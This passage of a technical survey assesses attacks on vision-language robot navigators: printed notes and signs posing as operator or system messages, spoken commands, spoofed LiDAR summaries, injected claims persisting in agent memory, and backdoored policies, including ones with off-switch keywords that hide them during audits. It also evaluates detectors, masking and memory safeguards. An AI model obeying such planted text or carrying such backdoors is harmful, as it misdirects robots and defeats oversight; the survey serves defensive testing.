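That small drop may come from a single trial. The paper doesn't state the size of the test set, but 68.8% and all the indoor rates in its main comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, apart from rounding, which suggests 16 trials. If so, the attack succeeded in 12 trials without the reminder and 11 with it. The 95% interval for 12 out of 16 runs from about 48% to 93%, so the test can't show whether the reminder helped. The figure of 16 is only an inference, and a few rates elsewhere in the paper don't fit it. The number of trials also seems to vary between attacks in the outdoor comparison, where the rates for three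 simpler attacks fit 22 out of 29, 11 out of 13 and 16 out of 19.

The indoor agent also performed poorly even without the attack. With GPT-4, its clean SPL was only 20 out of 100. With GPT-3.5, the attack cut its SPL from 14.3 to 3.56 but raised its average navigation error only from 8.49 m to 8.76 m, because the agent was already getting lost. The outdoor result is more convincing in this respect, since the attack raised that agent's error from 0 to 81.55 m.

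PINA is good evidence that text in the request can misdirect a planner, but its percentages are of little use for predicting how the attack would affect a robot on sale today. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer agents complete most routes of the same kind. A better model might resist the text or might follow it more competently.

### Noticing a note and obeying it

PINA's attacker has to get text into the request, whereas *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only printed text in the surroundings, with no access to the target system. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports ASRs of up to 72.8% for simulated drone landings, 81.8% for a driving agent and at least 87% for a real robotic car. These are the best results for software-tuned signs, and the attacker knew the system's standing instructions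 and could query the model beforehand. Hand-held signs often failed. In one example, a driving agent rightly ignored a one-word sign, then obeyed the same word in different colours. A tester who tries only one plain sign and sees it fail may therefore overestimate the system's resistance.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of printed notes, and it concerns a robot arm. The researchers placed a note beside three coloured baskets on a table with fruit and vegetables, photographed the table from above, and asked a VLM which item to pick up and where to put it. They tested every combination of three models, three layouts, three wordings of the command and 21 notes ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. One note, a harmless greeting, never led to an attacker's outcome.

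The hostile notes worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes written as if they came from an operator, a safety system or the robot's own software worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

When the command stated the full sorting rule instead of only naming the basket, the overall ASR rose from 19.2% to 31.8% with GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% with Gemini. Notes containing a new rule had no effect unless the command included a rule for them to replace. An assessor testing a navigator should therefore try both short requests and long ones with conditions, such as which rooms to avoid.

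Samarakoon and colleagues then separated two steps that a single ASR combines. They searched each model's written explanation for a reference to the note, and calculated how often the model obeyed when it had mentioned one:

$$ASR \approx P(\text{mentions the note}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{mentions the note})$$

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
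| Obeys, if it mentions the note | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| ASR without a defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| ASR with a warning to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ASR with a second model call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| ASR with all text masked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had similar ASRs for different reasons. GPT-4o's outputs usually didn't mention the note, and when they did, they usually complied with it. Gemini's outputs mentioned the note more often but also rejected it more often. The warning worked much better on Gemini, which suggests that it helps a model that already weighs the note against the command.

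Mentioning a note is an imperfect measure of noticing it. The answer format put the explanation after the item and the basket, so a model could have read the note, dismissed it and left it out of the explanation. The true rate of noticing is probably higher than the table shows, and the share of noticed notes that models obeyed is probably lower. A navigation test can measure noticing better by asking a copy of the agent, at the same step, to list all the text it can see.

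### What the three mitigations would cost a navigator

All three mitigations left the fruit-sorting task intact when the note was harmless. That task doesn't require reading, but many navigation tasks do. A robot that can't read room numbers or exit signs will struggle in a hospital. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a legged robot that reads warning signs and treats the ground near them as risky. Its VLM still understood the signs after the researchers had removed the specific directions and left only a general warning. Masking text would remove that protection. But a false warning sign could also make the robot avoid a safe path, so it needs some way to judge which signs to trust.

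Masking also depends on finding the text. In the photographs, each note lay at a fixed place below an overhead camera. A moving robot would see the note at changing sizes and angles, sometimes partly hidden, and the mask could fail in any frame. Each frame sent to the model also gives the attack another chance to succeed, so a test on single photographs can make a navigator look safer than it is.

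The assessor can measure both sides with two sets of errands. In the first, the text in the building is irrelevant to the errand, and a hostile note is posted along the route. In the second, the robot needs to read a real sign to find its goal. If a defence lowers the ASR in the first set but also lowers the success rate in the second, it has only replaced one kind of failure with another.

### False sensor readings turned into text

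Some language-model planners receive no images of obstacles, only a few lines of text that other software produces from the sensor data, which they treat as accurate. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this with a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2, a common system for passing messages between a robot's programs. One program divides the LiDAR scan into eight directions, writes whether each is clear or close, and adds that summary to the language model's standing instructions.

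The attacker in this test publishes false scans on the robot's internal network. The robot turned left when a scan showed a false obstacle ahead and stopped when a scan showed obstacles on all sides. It also stopped when the summary showed a clear path ahead and obstacles in the other seven directions. Each of the three false scans worked in all 30 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model tested.

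The 90 runs are three cases, each repeated 30 times with the model's random sampling turned off. In two of the cases, the model did what a sensible driver would do with the same information. The weakness is that nothing compared the scan with the camera, the wheel sensors or the previous scan. Under the definitions of the four kinds of attack, this counts as an adversarial attack on sensor data because the text contains a false description and no instruction.

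An attacker with this access could also send commands straight to the wheels, as Dorzhiev points out. False scans are harder to spot, because the robot's log shows an obstacle followed by a reasonable decision to stop. ROS 2 can require each program to prove its identity before it publishes a scan, but doesn't by default. Turning this on would block false scans from unauthorized programs. It wouldn't stop a laser aimed at the LiDAR, because the false reading would then come from the genuine sensor program.

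Dorzhiev also tested hostile text on labels that the robot reads, using five models and three kinds of wording. Model size did not predict resistance. Blunt attempts to override the model's instructions failed in all 100 runs against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter one. Over five runs against DeepSeek, one wording appeared to succeed every time, but over 100 it succeeded only 61 times. About 15 of the other 39 runs were timeouts, which counted as failed attacks. Excluding them, the success rate was roughly 72%.

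A filter that looked for suspicious wording stopped every attack it had rules for. When Dorzhiev disguised the text in 19 ways, 58 of 570 trials got past the filter and misdirected the robot. All 58 came from two of the disguises, so the 10.2% average is a poor estimate of the success rate for an attacker who has found one of them. The filter also never examined the LiDAR summary, which reached the model by another path. Attackers can also use spoken instructions, which worked in at least 29 of 30 runs per wording, even when the speech software garbled the sentence badly.

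### How a brief input becomes a lasting one

A note leaves the camera's view when the robot turns away, but the model may already have written about it. *AgenticNav* (2026), a navigator that follows spoken-style route instructions, includes the agent's reasons and actions from the last six steps in its prompt. If at step 10 the agent reads a note saying the study is closed and gives this as its reason for turning, that reason stays in the prompt for steps 11 to 16, whatever the camera shows.

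The six-step limit does not guarantee that the claim will disappear, because each new reason can repeat an old one. Suppose the model restates the claim in 30% of its reasons while the claim is in the prompt. The chance that all six of the next reasons omit it is then $0.7^6$, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, at least one new copy enters the history and stays there for six more steps. AgenticNav can also retrieve earlier images, so the note itself might return.

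Design choices affect how often the model repeats itself. *SeeNav-Agent* (2025) keeps five steps of actions and simulator feedback, such as which object blocked a move. This record leaves less room for false beliefs than the model's own reasoning would. By contrast, the prompt in *A Navigation Framework Utilizing Vision-Language Models* (2025) reinforces the agent's earlier reasoning. This is meant to keep the agent consistent, but it would probably also reinforce its mistakes.

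Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested hostile text in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controlled one or more robots. They added the text to the robot's list of observations, as if the robot had read it on a wall notice. How long the effect lasted depended on the wording. A robot that left its task after a false hazard notice always returned to it, but one that left after a message posing as a system override returned in only 20% of such runs.

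In a test with two robots, only one received the hostile observation. The robots used separate model calls but shared a memory. The false claim reached that memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's reasoning in four. In one run, the second robot carried out the attacker's action about 13 steps after the pair had finished the assigned task. A test that ended with the task would have missed this action. However, five runs are very few, and Nagaraja and colleagues had tried eleven other versions of the text before they found one that worked.

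The single-robot results also repeat the pattern of the altered sofa. When placed in the observation list, the three most commanding kinds of text achieved on average 63% of a two-action goal, but only 15% of a goal that needed four actions in order. When placed in the request, they achieved 35% to 60% of the four-action goal, because the system's planner read the request and turned it into subtasks. In 10 of 80 runs, the robot finished both its own task and the attacker's, so measuring only its success rate would have missed the attack.

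Whether the text survives the end of the task depends on what the system saves. *NavHarness* (2026) starts a new conversation for each task, discarding the transcript but keeping notes about the house and a record of earlier tasks. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) automatically saves dialogue linked to places, though it can mark a record as retired. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, tracks hostile instructions from first exposure to later action, through much the same stages as the earlier memory benchmarks.

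To measure the lasting effect, the tester shows the note for one step, removes it, and searches each later prompt for the claim in any wording. The tester can then run the two-copy recovery test, deleting the sentences that repeat the claim from only one copy's history. If both copies still avoid the study, the claim has probably reached the map or another store.

### A test matrix

As in the card test, each row below needs runs under three conditions: with the harmless control, with the misleading input left in place, and with the misleading input removed partway through. Running 50 errands three times each under every condition takes 450 runs per row. An assessor who can't test every row might start with notes, speech, objects and lights if the robot works in a shop, and with the camera stream and sensor messages if it sends its data over a network.

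| Channel | Access to prepare the attack | Access to carry it out | How long the input lasts | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's appearance (Yang and colleagues) | Policy weights and a 3D model of the building | A visit to place or alter the object | While the object is in view | The same object, unaltered |
| Camera stream (*AdvNav*) | Repeated runs of the same task, ideally with action probabilities | Control of the robot's images | As long as that control lasts | Random haze of equal strength |
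| Lighting (Li and colleagues) | Repeated runs; a copy of the policy for well-timed switching | A light switch, or the building's lighting system | Until normal light returns | Random brightness and random switching |
| Text in the request (Liu and colleagues) | A similar agent to practise on | Control of part of the request | The whole task, if the request stays in the prompt | A harmless sentence of similar length |
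| Printed note (Samarakoon and colleagues; Burbano and colleagues) | None for a plain note; queries to the model for a tuned sign | A brief visit | While the note is legible | A friendly note in the same place |
| Speech (Dorzhiev) | None for a plain command | Being within range of the microphone | While the transcript stays in the prompt | An unrelated remark |
| Sensor messages (Dorzhiev) | Knowledge of the message format | Access to the robot's internal network | Until true readings replace the false ones | A real obstacle in the same position |
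| Text history (Nagaraja and colleagues; *AgenticNav*) | None beyond the original attack | Any channel that the model describes in writing | The history window, renewed each time the model repeats the claim | The same history without the claim |

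## Detecting and removing a backdoor in the policy

A developer who finds a suspicious object by testing with paired scenes has to decide what to do about the policy. Even a developer who finds nothing may want protection, since an untested trigger could remain. The options, roughly in order of effort, are to check where the weights and data came from, inspect the model, monitor it while it runs, clean it, or replace it. Researchers have also tested image filters and warnings in the prompt, which some developers will be tempted to try first.

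### Filters and warnings

He et al. changed the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation of their backdoored agent's input images. At every setting they tried, the attack success rate stayed at 100% and the agent still completed more than 60% of ordinary routes. This is not surprising, because the trigger, a yoga ball, is still recognisable in dim light.

Harsher filters did no better on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which output robot actions directly. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) tested JPEG compression and additive noise against two backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE. With the trigger in view, the robot arm failed every task under either filter. On the longest tasks, the noise also lowered the BadVLA policy's success rate without the trigger from 94% to 85%.

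Zhan and colleagues added a warning against harmful actions to their household robot's standing instructions, and the attack success rate fell from 77.9% to 64.7%. In a separate test, they had a language model reword the original instructions without changing their meaning, and the rate fell to 65.9%. The warning may therefore have helped only because it changed the text of the instructions, regardless of what it said.

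### Checking where the weights and data came from

This check requires records but no access to the model's internals. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released. It does not protect against the attackers in the IPR and BEAT studies, because they publish the backdoored model themselves.

A developer who downloads a model and trains it further on carefully checked data can't assume that the result is clean. After further training on clean data, one INFUSE policy completed 97.6% of ordinary tasks but none of 500 tasks with the trigger present. The developer therefore needs the model's whole history, including the base model and every later round of training.

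Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough to give the IPR backdoor an ASR of 94%, even after reinforcement learning. If outsiders contribute demonstrated routes, the developer can list every "stop" label that comes before the end of a route, since a correct demonstration stops only once. This would expose the kind of relabelling that IPR uses, but not a backdoor that makes the robot take a plausible wrong turn. Where many homes train one policy, the server can also filter their updates, although the federated defence described earlier left a serious backdoor in place.

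### Inspecting the model

Inspecting a policy for a backdoor requires its weights and, for some methods, a trusted earlier version. Fu and colleagues tested a weight audit that ranks the model's parts by how much they differ from the trusted version, then resets the 20% that differ most. They measured the remaining damage as the share of ordinary success lost when the trigger is present. After the audit, this averaged 99.9% for the BadVLA backdoor and 60.1% for the INFUSE backdoor, with INFUSE ranging from 20.9% to 98.9% across four sets of tasks. They also tried pruning, which removes suspicious units from the network. In the only complete pair of tests, the pruned policy failed all 500 ordinary tasks.

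Zhan and colleagues tried to detect backdoor actions with activation clustering. They split the features from the model's last layer into two groups, hoping that one would contain the backdoor actions. The suspicious group contained 45% of the backdoor actions and 35% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 actions came from the backdoor, the method would flag about 351 actions, of which four or five would be backdoor actions. The method also needs recordings in which the trigger was active, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger may have none.

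### Watching the policy while it runs

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that needs the policy's internal features and recordings of ordinary runs, but no clean copy of the policy. A VLA model turns its images and instruction into tokens, each a list of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. One part of TMT learns what the tokens entering the stack normally look like, given those from the previous decision. The other learns how tokens normally change between neighbouring layers:

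$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $H_\ell$ holds the tokens at layer $\ell$, and $\sigma_\ell$ is a scale that makes changes at different layers comparable. A small network predicts $\Delta_\ell$ from $H_\ell$, and large errors suggest that something unusual is affecting the decision. An alarm from either part is enough to flag the decision.

The main test used a simulated robot arm on tasks that the detector had not encountered in training.

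| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs caught | Clean runs with a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A white patch makes the robot fail | 100% | 0.57% | 0 decisions |
| GoBA | An object makes the robot pursue another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.28 decisions |
| DropVLA | A word and a dot together make the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 decisions |

The delay is measured only on the runs that TMT caught. Each decision can produce several movements, so an alarm five or six decisions late may come after the robot has dropped what it was holding.

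These rates also depend on the first part of TMT having already caught a suspicious run on a familiar task, because the software examines that run to choose which pair of layers the second part monitors. On unfamiliar tasks, the first part alone caught only 0.57% of GoBA runs, so a robot that first encounters a trigger in an unfamiliar place would probably have much less protection than the table suggests.

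On a real robot arm, TMT caught every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with 60 clean runs. If so, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. RND, an older and simpler method that measures how unfamiliar the robot's own state is, did equally well, which suggests the physical test was fairly easy.

### Finding the trigger and painting over it

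Fu and colleagues try to find the trigger in the image and paint over it so that the robot can continue to its goal, which an alarm alone would not achieve. Their method needs the model's hidden states and attention weights, permission to alter each image before the policy receives it, and a small set of clean runs.

The software first calculates a suspicion score $R$ from the model's uncertainty about different parts of the image. With both BadVLA and INFUSE, the trigger made this uncertainty unusually even across the image. If $R$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software looks for small regions that gain attention in the later layers, and masks them one at a time. It accepts a region $S$ only if masking it returns the score to normal:

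$$R(M_S(X)) \le \tau$$

where $M_S(X)$ is the image $X$ with the region masked. The region can cover at most 16 of the 256 image tokens, or about 6% of the picture. The software then fills it in to match its surroundings. If no region passes the test, the robot should halt.

The detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. With the trigger present, masking raised task success from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6% across the four sets of tasks. Most of the remaining loss for BadVLA came from masking the wrong area, since average success was 96.1% when the researchers supplied the trigger's location and 90.2% when the software had to find it.

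On a real robot arm, with a purple block as the trigger, the defence raised the number of successes out of 30 from 1 to 15 on one task and from 1 to 24 on the other. Without the trigger, the same policy had succeeded 17 times on the first task and 28 times on the second. In simulated clean runs, monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to decisions that took a little over 100 milliseconds.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe a related method called Bera, which reconstructs suspicious visual tokens. It builds a reference from about a fifth of the robot's successful runs and measures how far each token departs from it:

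$$s_j = (b_j - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b_j - \mu)$$

The vector $b_j$ holds the features of token $j$, while $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference features. Bera selects tokens that have a high score and also attract unusual attention in the deeper layers. A decoder trained on images from the robot's own tasks then redraws the corresponding parts of the image, and the policy receives the result.

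Across two VLA models and four tasks, Bera reduced the attack success rate from at least 90% to between 3.3% and 13.3%, and lowered clean success by at most 3.3 percentage points. The robot did not always complete its original task when the attack was prevented. With one of the models, the attack still succeeded in 8.3% of trials on average, and the robot completed its original task in 74.2%. If both averages come from comparable trials, the robot failed in some other way in the remaining 17.5%. Each individual rate is based on only 30 trials, and Li and colleagues don't report detection, false alarms or delay separately.

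### A 1% false alarm rate over a 100-step route

A detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of steps sounds accurate. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean 100-step route is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63.4\%$$

Most alarms would then be false, because triggers are rare. For example, an active trigger might appear on 10 of the 10,000 routes the robot drives.

| False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Clean routes with a false alarm | Share of alarmed routes with a real attack |
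|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per step | All 10 (assumed) | 6,333 | 0.16% |
| 8.57% per route (TMT's rate for GoBA) | 8.3 on average | 856 | 1.0% |
| 0.57% per route (TMT's rate for BadVLA) | All 10 | 57 | 15% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of routes, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

Real steps aren't independent, because consecutive images look alike and false alarms tend to come in clusters. If a 100-step route behaves like ten independent stretches, the 63.4% falls to 9.6%. The only reliable way to measure the actual rate is to count alarms over complete clean routes. *TMT* sets the threshold for its first part this way, using the highest score from each clean run. These routes must be as long as those in normal service, because a threshold that causes false alarms on 1% of 100-step routes could cause them on about 3% of 300-step routes. The developer also needs several hundred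 routes, since the 99th percentile of 30 scores is little more than the highest score.

The disruption a false alarm causes depends on what the robot does next. If the robot halts, a detector with the false-alarm rate in the first row would stop most deliveries in a hospital. Taking a second look from another position instead might delay the robot by a few seconds.

### From a tabletop to a hallway

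All three defences were developed for robots that handle objects, usually with a camera facing a familiar workspace. Some of their assumptions are much less likely to hold for a robot that moves through a building.

The detector relies on clean recordings to show what normal images look like. But a navigator's view changes at every step, and a new building is at least as unfamiliar to the detector as a new tabletop task. *TMT* compares familiar and unfamiliar tasks under the GoBA attack, which gives an idea of how much unfamiliarity worsens detection.

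| Detector | Familiar tasks: caught / false alarms | Unfamiliar tasks: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TMT, first part only | 95.4% / 0.4% | 0.57% / 1.14% |
| TMT, both parts | 95.4% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% |
| RND | 85.8% / 3.4% | 0.57% / 37.4% |
| TrustVLA | 18.6% / 22.2% | 18.0% / 50.9% |

A developer should therefore record clean routes in the building where the robot will work, at different times of day and with furniture moved. Using more clean samples can also reduce false alarms. When Fu and colleagues calibrated their score on five clean samples, it wrongly flagged 17.2% of other clean samples, compared with 2.5% when they used 40.

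TrustVLA's poor results here are hard to interpret because they come from a competing project, which may have tuned the method less carefully than the original project did. TrustVLA also reports some success when the trigger is a physical block. The type of attack may matter more than the type of trigger, since BadVLA disrupts the robot's behaviour while GoBA gives it a different but coherent goal.

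The second assumption is that the trigger is small. In a square camera image covering 90 degrees horizontally and vertically, a door 0.9 m wide and 2 m high fills more than 6% of the picture when the robot is within about 2.7 m. A yoga ball 65 cm across does so within about 1.15 m. TrustVLA could remove either object from a distance but might find no acceptable region as the robot comes closer, which is when the backdoor is most likely to activate. A filter in Bera may also transfer poorly to navigation because it sorts image tokens into six groups to match the six joints of an arm, and a wheeled robot has no obvious equivalent.

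Painting over an everyday object can also remove something the robot needs. If the trigger is a door, the edited image may hide the way out. If it's a painting, the robot may need to see it to follow an instruction to turn left there. The edited image should therefore go only to the policy, while obstacle avoidance keeps using the original depth readings. Some triggers in *FlowHijack* are object states, such as an upside-down cup, and the equivalent in a corridor might be a door left ajar. Bera was also less effective against a red bottle cap, which suited the scene, than against a checkerboard or a circular block.

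The last assumption, that an attack looks different from normal behaviour, is the weakest for IPR. Stopping is a legitimate action, and the clean agent fails about a third of its routes, so an early stop is weak evidence of an attack. A detector that monitors movements therefore has almost no evidence to use. TMT examines internal features, which might still reveal the trigger, but it would have to raise the alarm before the stop takes effect. If the robot halts in response to an alarm, the attacker still gets the intended result.

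Unlike a robot arm holding a knife, a navigation agent can usually postpone a stop safely. When the policy outputs "stop", the software could first turn the robot to look around and use a model from another source to check whether the destination is in view. If it isn't, the robot continues under a second policy. This check adds little overhead to an ordinary run and doesn't require identifying the trigger. It would not help against a backdoor that sends the robot to the wrong room by a series of plausible turns.

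### Backdoors with two conditions or an off switch

Two of the three robot-arm backdoors in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, published in November 2026, need several conditions at once and also have an off switch. In each, one key word in the request activates the backdoor and another suppresses it, even while the physical trigger remains. The attack success rate was between 63% and 71% with the first word and zero with the second. When the backdoor needed three conditions, no one or two of them activated it.

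An attacker who can influence the requests used in an audit could also use the off switch to keep the policy behaving normally throughout, so the audit would miss the backdoor. Testers should write their own requests and keep the exact text, including punctuation and tags.

Common detectors helped little. A detector that looks for outlying actions flagged 1% to 18% of the triggered inputs for the two switchable backdoors, at a setting that allowed it to flag about 10% of clean inputs. Comparing actions with and without the trigger exposed all the backdoors in the main test, but a defender can do that only after finding the trigger. These results come mostly from predictions on recorded images. The demonstration on a physical arm used scripted movements, so it doesn't show how well a trained backdoor would work on one.

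Monitoring the model's internal features is more promising because the defender doesn't have to guess which conditions trigger the backdoor. TMT caught 73.6% of runs with DropVLA, which needs both a word and a visual mark. Methods that search the image for a trigger would miss one of the November backdoors because it responds to the arm's starting pose and a word.

Unfamiliar tags in the same format as the key word activated the backdoor in 10% to 48% of trials, while ordinary phrases with a similar meaning never did. Testers should therefore include some made-up tags among their phrases. During normal use, another model could restate each request in plain language before the policy receives it. This would probably remove the key word, but it would not stop an object, such as a yoga ball, from acting as a trigger.

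### Cleaning or replacing the policy

The simplest way to clean a policy is to train it further on clean data. Zhan and colleagues report that a small number of these training steps reduced the ASR of their backdoor to 0%, but they warn that the computing cost may be too high for many users. They don't report how well the cleaned robot performed ordinary tasks. INFUSE survived training on clean data, and ordinary reinforcement learning weakened IPR but did not remove it. Further training is worth trying when the developer can afford it, but a lower loss on clean data doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

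A developer who knows the trigger can use a more direct method. In a preliminary test, *TMT* copied the backdoored policy and kept the original fixed as a teacher. The teacher chose an action based on an image without the trigger, and the software carried out that action in two matching scenes, one with the trigger and one without. The copy then learned to give the teacher's action in both. With the trigger present, success rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three attacks, while success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

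This method needs paired images with and without the trigger, but no separate clean policy. A tester who used paired scenes to find a suspicious vase already has most of these images. The training set should show the vase at many distances and angles, and the test set should use new distances and angles. Even then, the method removes only the response to that vase, so a second trigger could remain.

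Replacing the policy is safer when its history is unknown and a trusted alternative exists. In a modular agent such as VLFM, the developer can replace only the suspect component. For example, they can replace a learned driving policy with a classical path planner, which has no trained weights in which to hide a backdoor. If the agent is a single network, the developer has to replace all of it, which may reduce performance. The new policy should come from a different base model, because two policies trained from the same compromised base could share a backdoor like INFUSE.

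## Guarding what is written to memory and undoing the damage

Replacing a backdoored policy doesn't remove false entries from the agent's map. If the new policy loads that map, it inherits all of them, whether they came from a printed card, a wrong position estimate or the old policy. The developer has to protect the memory separately, by limiting what a new entry can do and by keeping enough of a record to remove it later.

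### A procedure for each entry

In the card test, the detector reports a chair in the bathroom, where there is only a cardboard box with a card on it. A guarded memory would handle this false label in six steps.

1. Record the source: the image, the model that produced the label, the robot's estimated position and the current task. A summary or merged map cell keeps a list of the entries that went into it.
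2. Hold the label as provisional. It may send the robot to take a look, but it can't yet end the search, mark a room as searched or enter another robot's map.
3. Seek independent evidence, from a different position and, for important decisions, from a different sensor or model.
4. Limit what the label can influence, even after confirmation. A camera label can suggest a destination, but it shouldn't overrule a depth reading that shows a wall.
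5. Let the label expire unless new observations support it. A copy inherits the expiry date of the original, or each new summary would restart the clock.
6. Log the inputs in order, on a separate machine, so that the developer can rebuild the map without the suspect ones.

| Step | Cost in time | Cost in storage | Cost in missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Almost none | A short record per entry, longer for merged cells | None directly |
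| Provisional status | Second visits | One field per entry | Real objects that the robot glimpses once and never confirms |
| Independent evidence | Extra movement, or a second model's running time | The second model's weights | Real objects that either check fails to recognise |
| Limited influence | Detours when a true entry can't close off a room | A list of permitted uses | Objects not reached before the step limit |
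| Expiry | Repeated searches | Negative, since it frees space | Objects the robot once knew about |
| Log | None while driving, but a rebuild may be slow | The largest of the six | None |

The log takes a lot of storage because it has to hold images. Replaying a recorded "chair" label would restore the same false label, so rebuilding the memory requires the original image and a better detector. At 100 kB per image and 500 steps per search, one search takes 50 MB, and 100 searches a day take 5 GB. The images also show somebody's home, and that privacy risk is a reason to delete them after a few weeks even if storage is cheap.

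Letting memory entries expire may barely reduce the performance of an agent like VTM-Nav, which did almost as well without its memory of earlier tasks. Entries about walls can expire later than entries about chairs.

The long-term memory survey by Lin and colleagues describes agents whose stored notes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. The survey also warns that a claim can gain undue authority when it is summarized or when a trusted tool repeats it. The software should therefore record each claim's source itself instead of asking the language model where the claim came from. Even an accurate source record doesn't expose a false label caused by a poster, because the label did come from the robot's own camera. For physical attacks, the record mainly helps find the damage afterwards.

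### Navigators that already doubt their evidence

Some object-search agents follow parts of this procedure because detectors make honest mistakes. An, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Evidence Regulation via Relational Bias for Zero-Shot Object Navigation*, describe one called SER-Nav. It keeps several possible labels for each object, multiplies each label's accumulated support across views by its confidence, and uses the label with the highest product. It then scores each frontier $f$ as

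$$\tilde{S}(f) = \frac{S^0(f) + A(f)}{1 + I(f) + C(f)}$$

where $S^0$ is the original match with the target, $A$ is support from the target or related objects nearby, $C$ is the cost of getting there, and $I$ is the inhibition from look-alike objects and failed visits. The inhibition from a failed visit fades with time, and consistent new evidence can override it.

On the second version of HM3D, SER-Nav succeeded in 74.5% of searches. Success fell to 66.7% without the competition between labels, to 69.8% without inhibition from look-alikes, and to 71.3% without the record of failed visits. On the first version of HM3D, An and colleagues report 60.5% for SER-Nav, compared with 52.5% for VLFM with the same pair of detectors.

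ConsistNav focuses more on when a stored candidate may control the robot. A candidate must pass through three stages: suspicion, approach and verification. The robot may stop only after at least two target detections, a close approach, sufficient confidence, enough observations, more supporting than contrary sightings, and a good match between image and text.

Wang and colleagues left the detectors, mapping and path planner unchanged and raised success from 76.2% to 84.2% on the second version of HM3D, from 59.6% to 63.2% on the first, and from 39.2% to 50.6% on Matterport3D. Of the eight-point gain on the second version of HM3D, the candidate memory alone contributed 0.9 points, staged commitment added 3.9, and controls on spinning, stalling and unverified stops added 3.2. This is good evidence for step 4, since most of the benefit came from restricting what a stored entry could do.

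The caution also made the robot run out of places to explore more often. On Matterport3D, this happened in 10.52% of the 2,195 searches, up from 4.92%, or in about 231 searches, up from 108. Wang and colleagues explain that searches now fail where the robot would once have pursued a weak candidate. Timeouts fell by 10.21 percentage points, so the caution was still worthwhile.

None of these figures measures resistance to an attacker. An AdvOF object is misrecognized from many angles, so in SER-Nav its false label would gain support with every view and be chosen over the correct one. The object might pass ConsistNav's verification for the same reason, although it would have to fool the detector and a separate image-text model at once.

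An attacker could also use the safeguards to steer the robot away from the real chair. Suppose the study frontier has a combined match and support of 0.6 and a path cost of 0.2, which gives a score of 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, while the kitchen scores 0.35. If the attacker puts a look-alike beside the study door and it adds an inhibition of 0.8, the study's score falls to 0.6/2.0, or 0.3, and the robot tries the kitchen first. An attacker who blocks the view of a real chair during verification might also get it recorded as a failed candidate.

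An adversarial test of either navigator would therefore need to add at least three things to the ordinary benchmark: an object that looks wrong from many sides, a look-alike placed next to the real target, and a real target that the robot can't verify on its first visit. In each case, the tester removes the cause partway through and records how long the robot keeps pursuing the wrong object or avoiding the right one. SER-Nav's list of related and confusing objects also needs testing, because success fell to 61.2% when An and colleagues replaced it with random relations. An attacker who can edit that list could therefore impair navigation without changing the map.

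### Moving the camera to expose a patch

ConsistNav looks again when it gets close. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, went further and trained a system to choose the views that would help most. One network combines the current image $o_t$ with a summary $b_{t-1}$ of the earlier ones and predicts the label $y$. A second network chooses the next camera angle. Ideally, it picks the view that most reduces the uncertainty about the label:

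$$H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when the system is certain of one answer. During training, Wu and colleagues covered part of the image with random noise rather than patches from a particular attack, so that the system wouldn't learn to recognise only that attack.

The main test was face recognition, with up to four views per face and a patch covering 8% of the image. The strongest standard attack used a patch designed to keep working as the viewpoint changed. Without a defence, it let the attacker pass as someone else in 89.0% of trials and avoid recognition in 98.0%. The defence cut those rates to 7.2% and 13.7%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.5%. A patch adapted to the defence succeeded in 8.3% and 22.1% of trials. Wu and colleagues had to approximate this adapted attack because the full calculation needed too much memory,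 so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

For someone designing a robot's memory, the most useful result comes from the ablation test. Combining views from random angles in a simple way cut the success rate of three less view-robust impersonation patches to between 4% and 8%, but the view-robust patch still succeeded 76.8% of the time. A network trained to combine the random views lowered this to 30.8%, choosing the views lowered it to 11.3%, and training with noise patches lowered it to 7.2%. Collecting more pictures is therefore a poor defence on its own against an object designed to work from many viewpoints.

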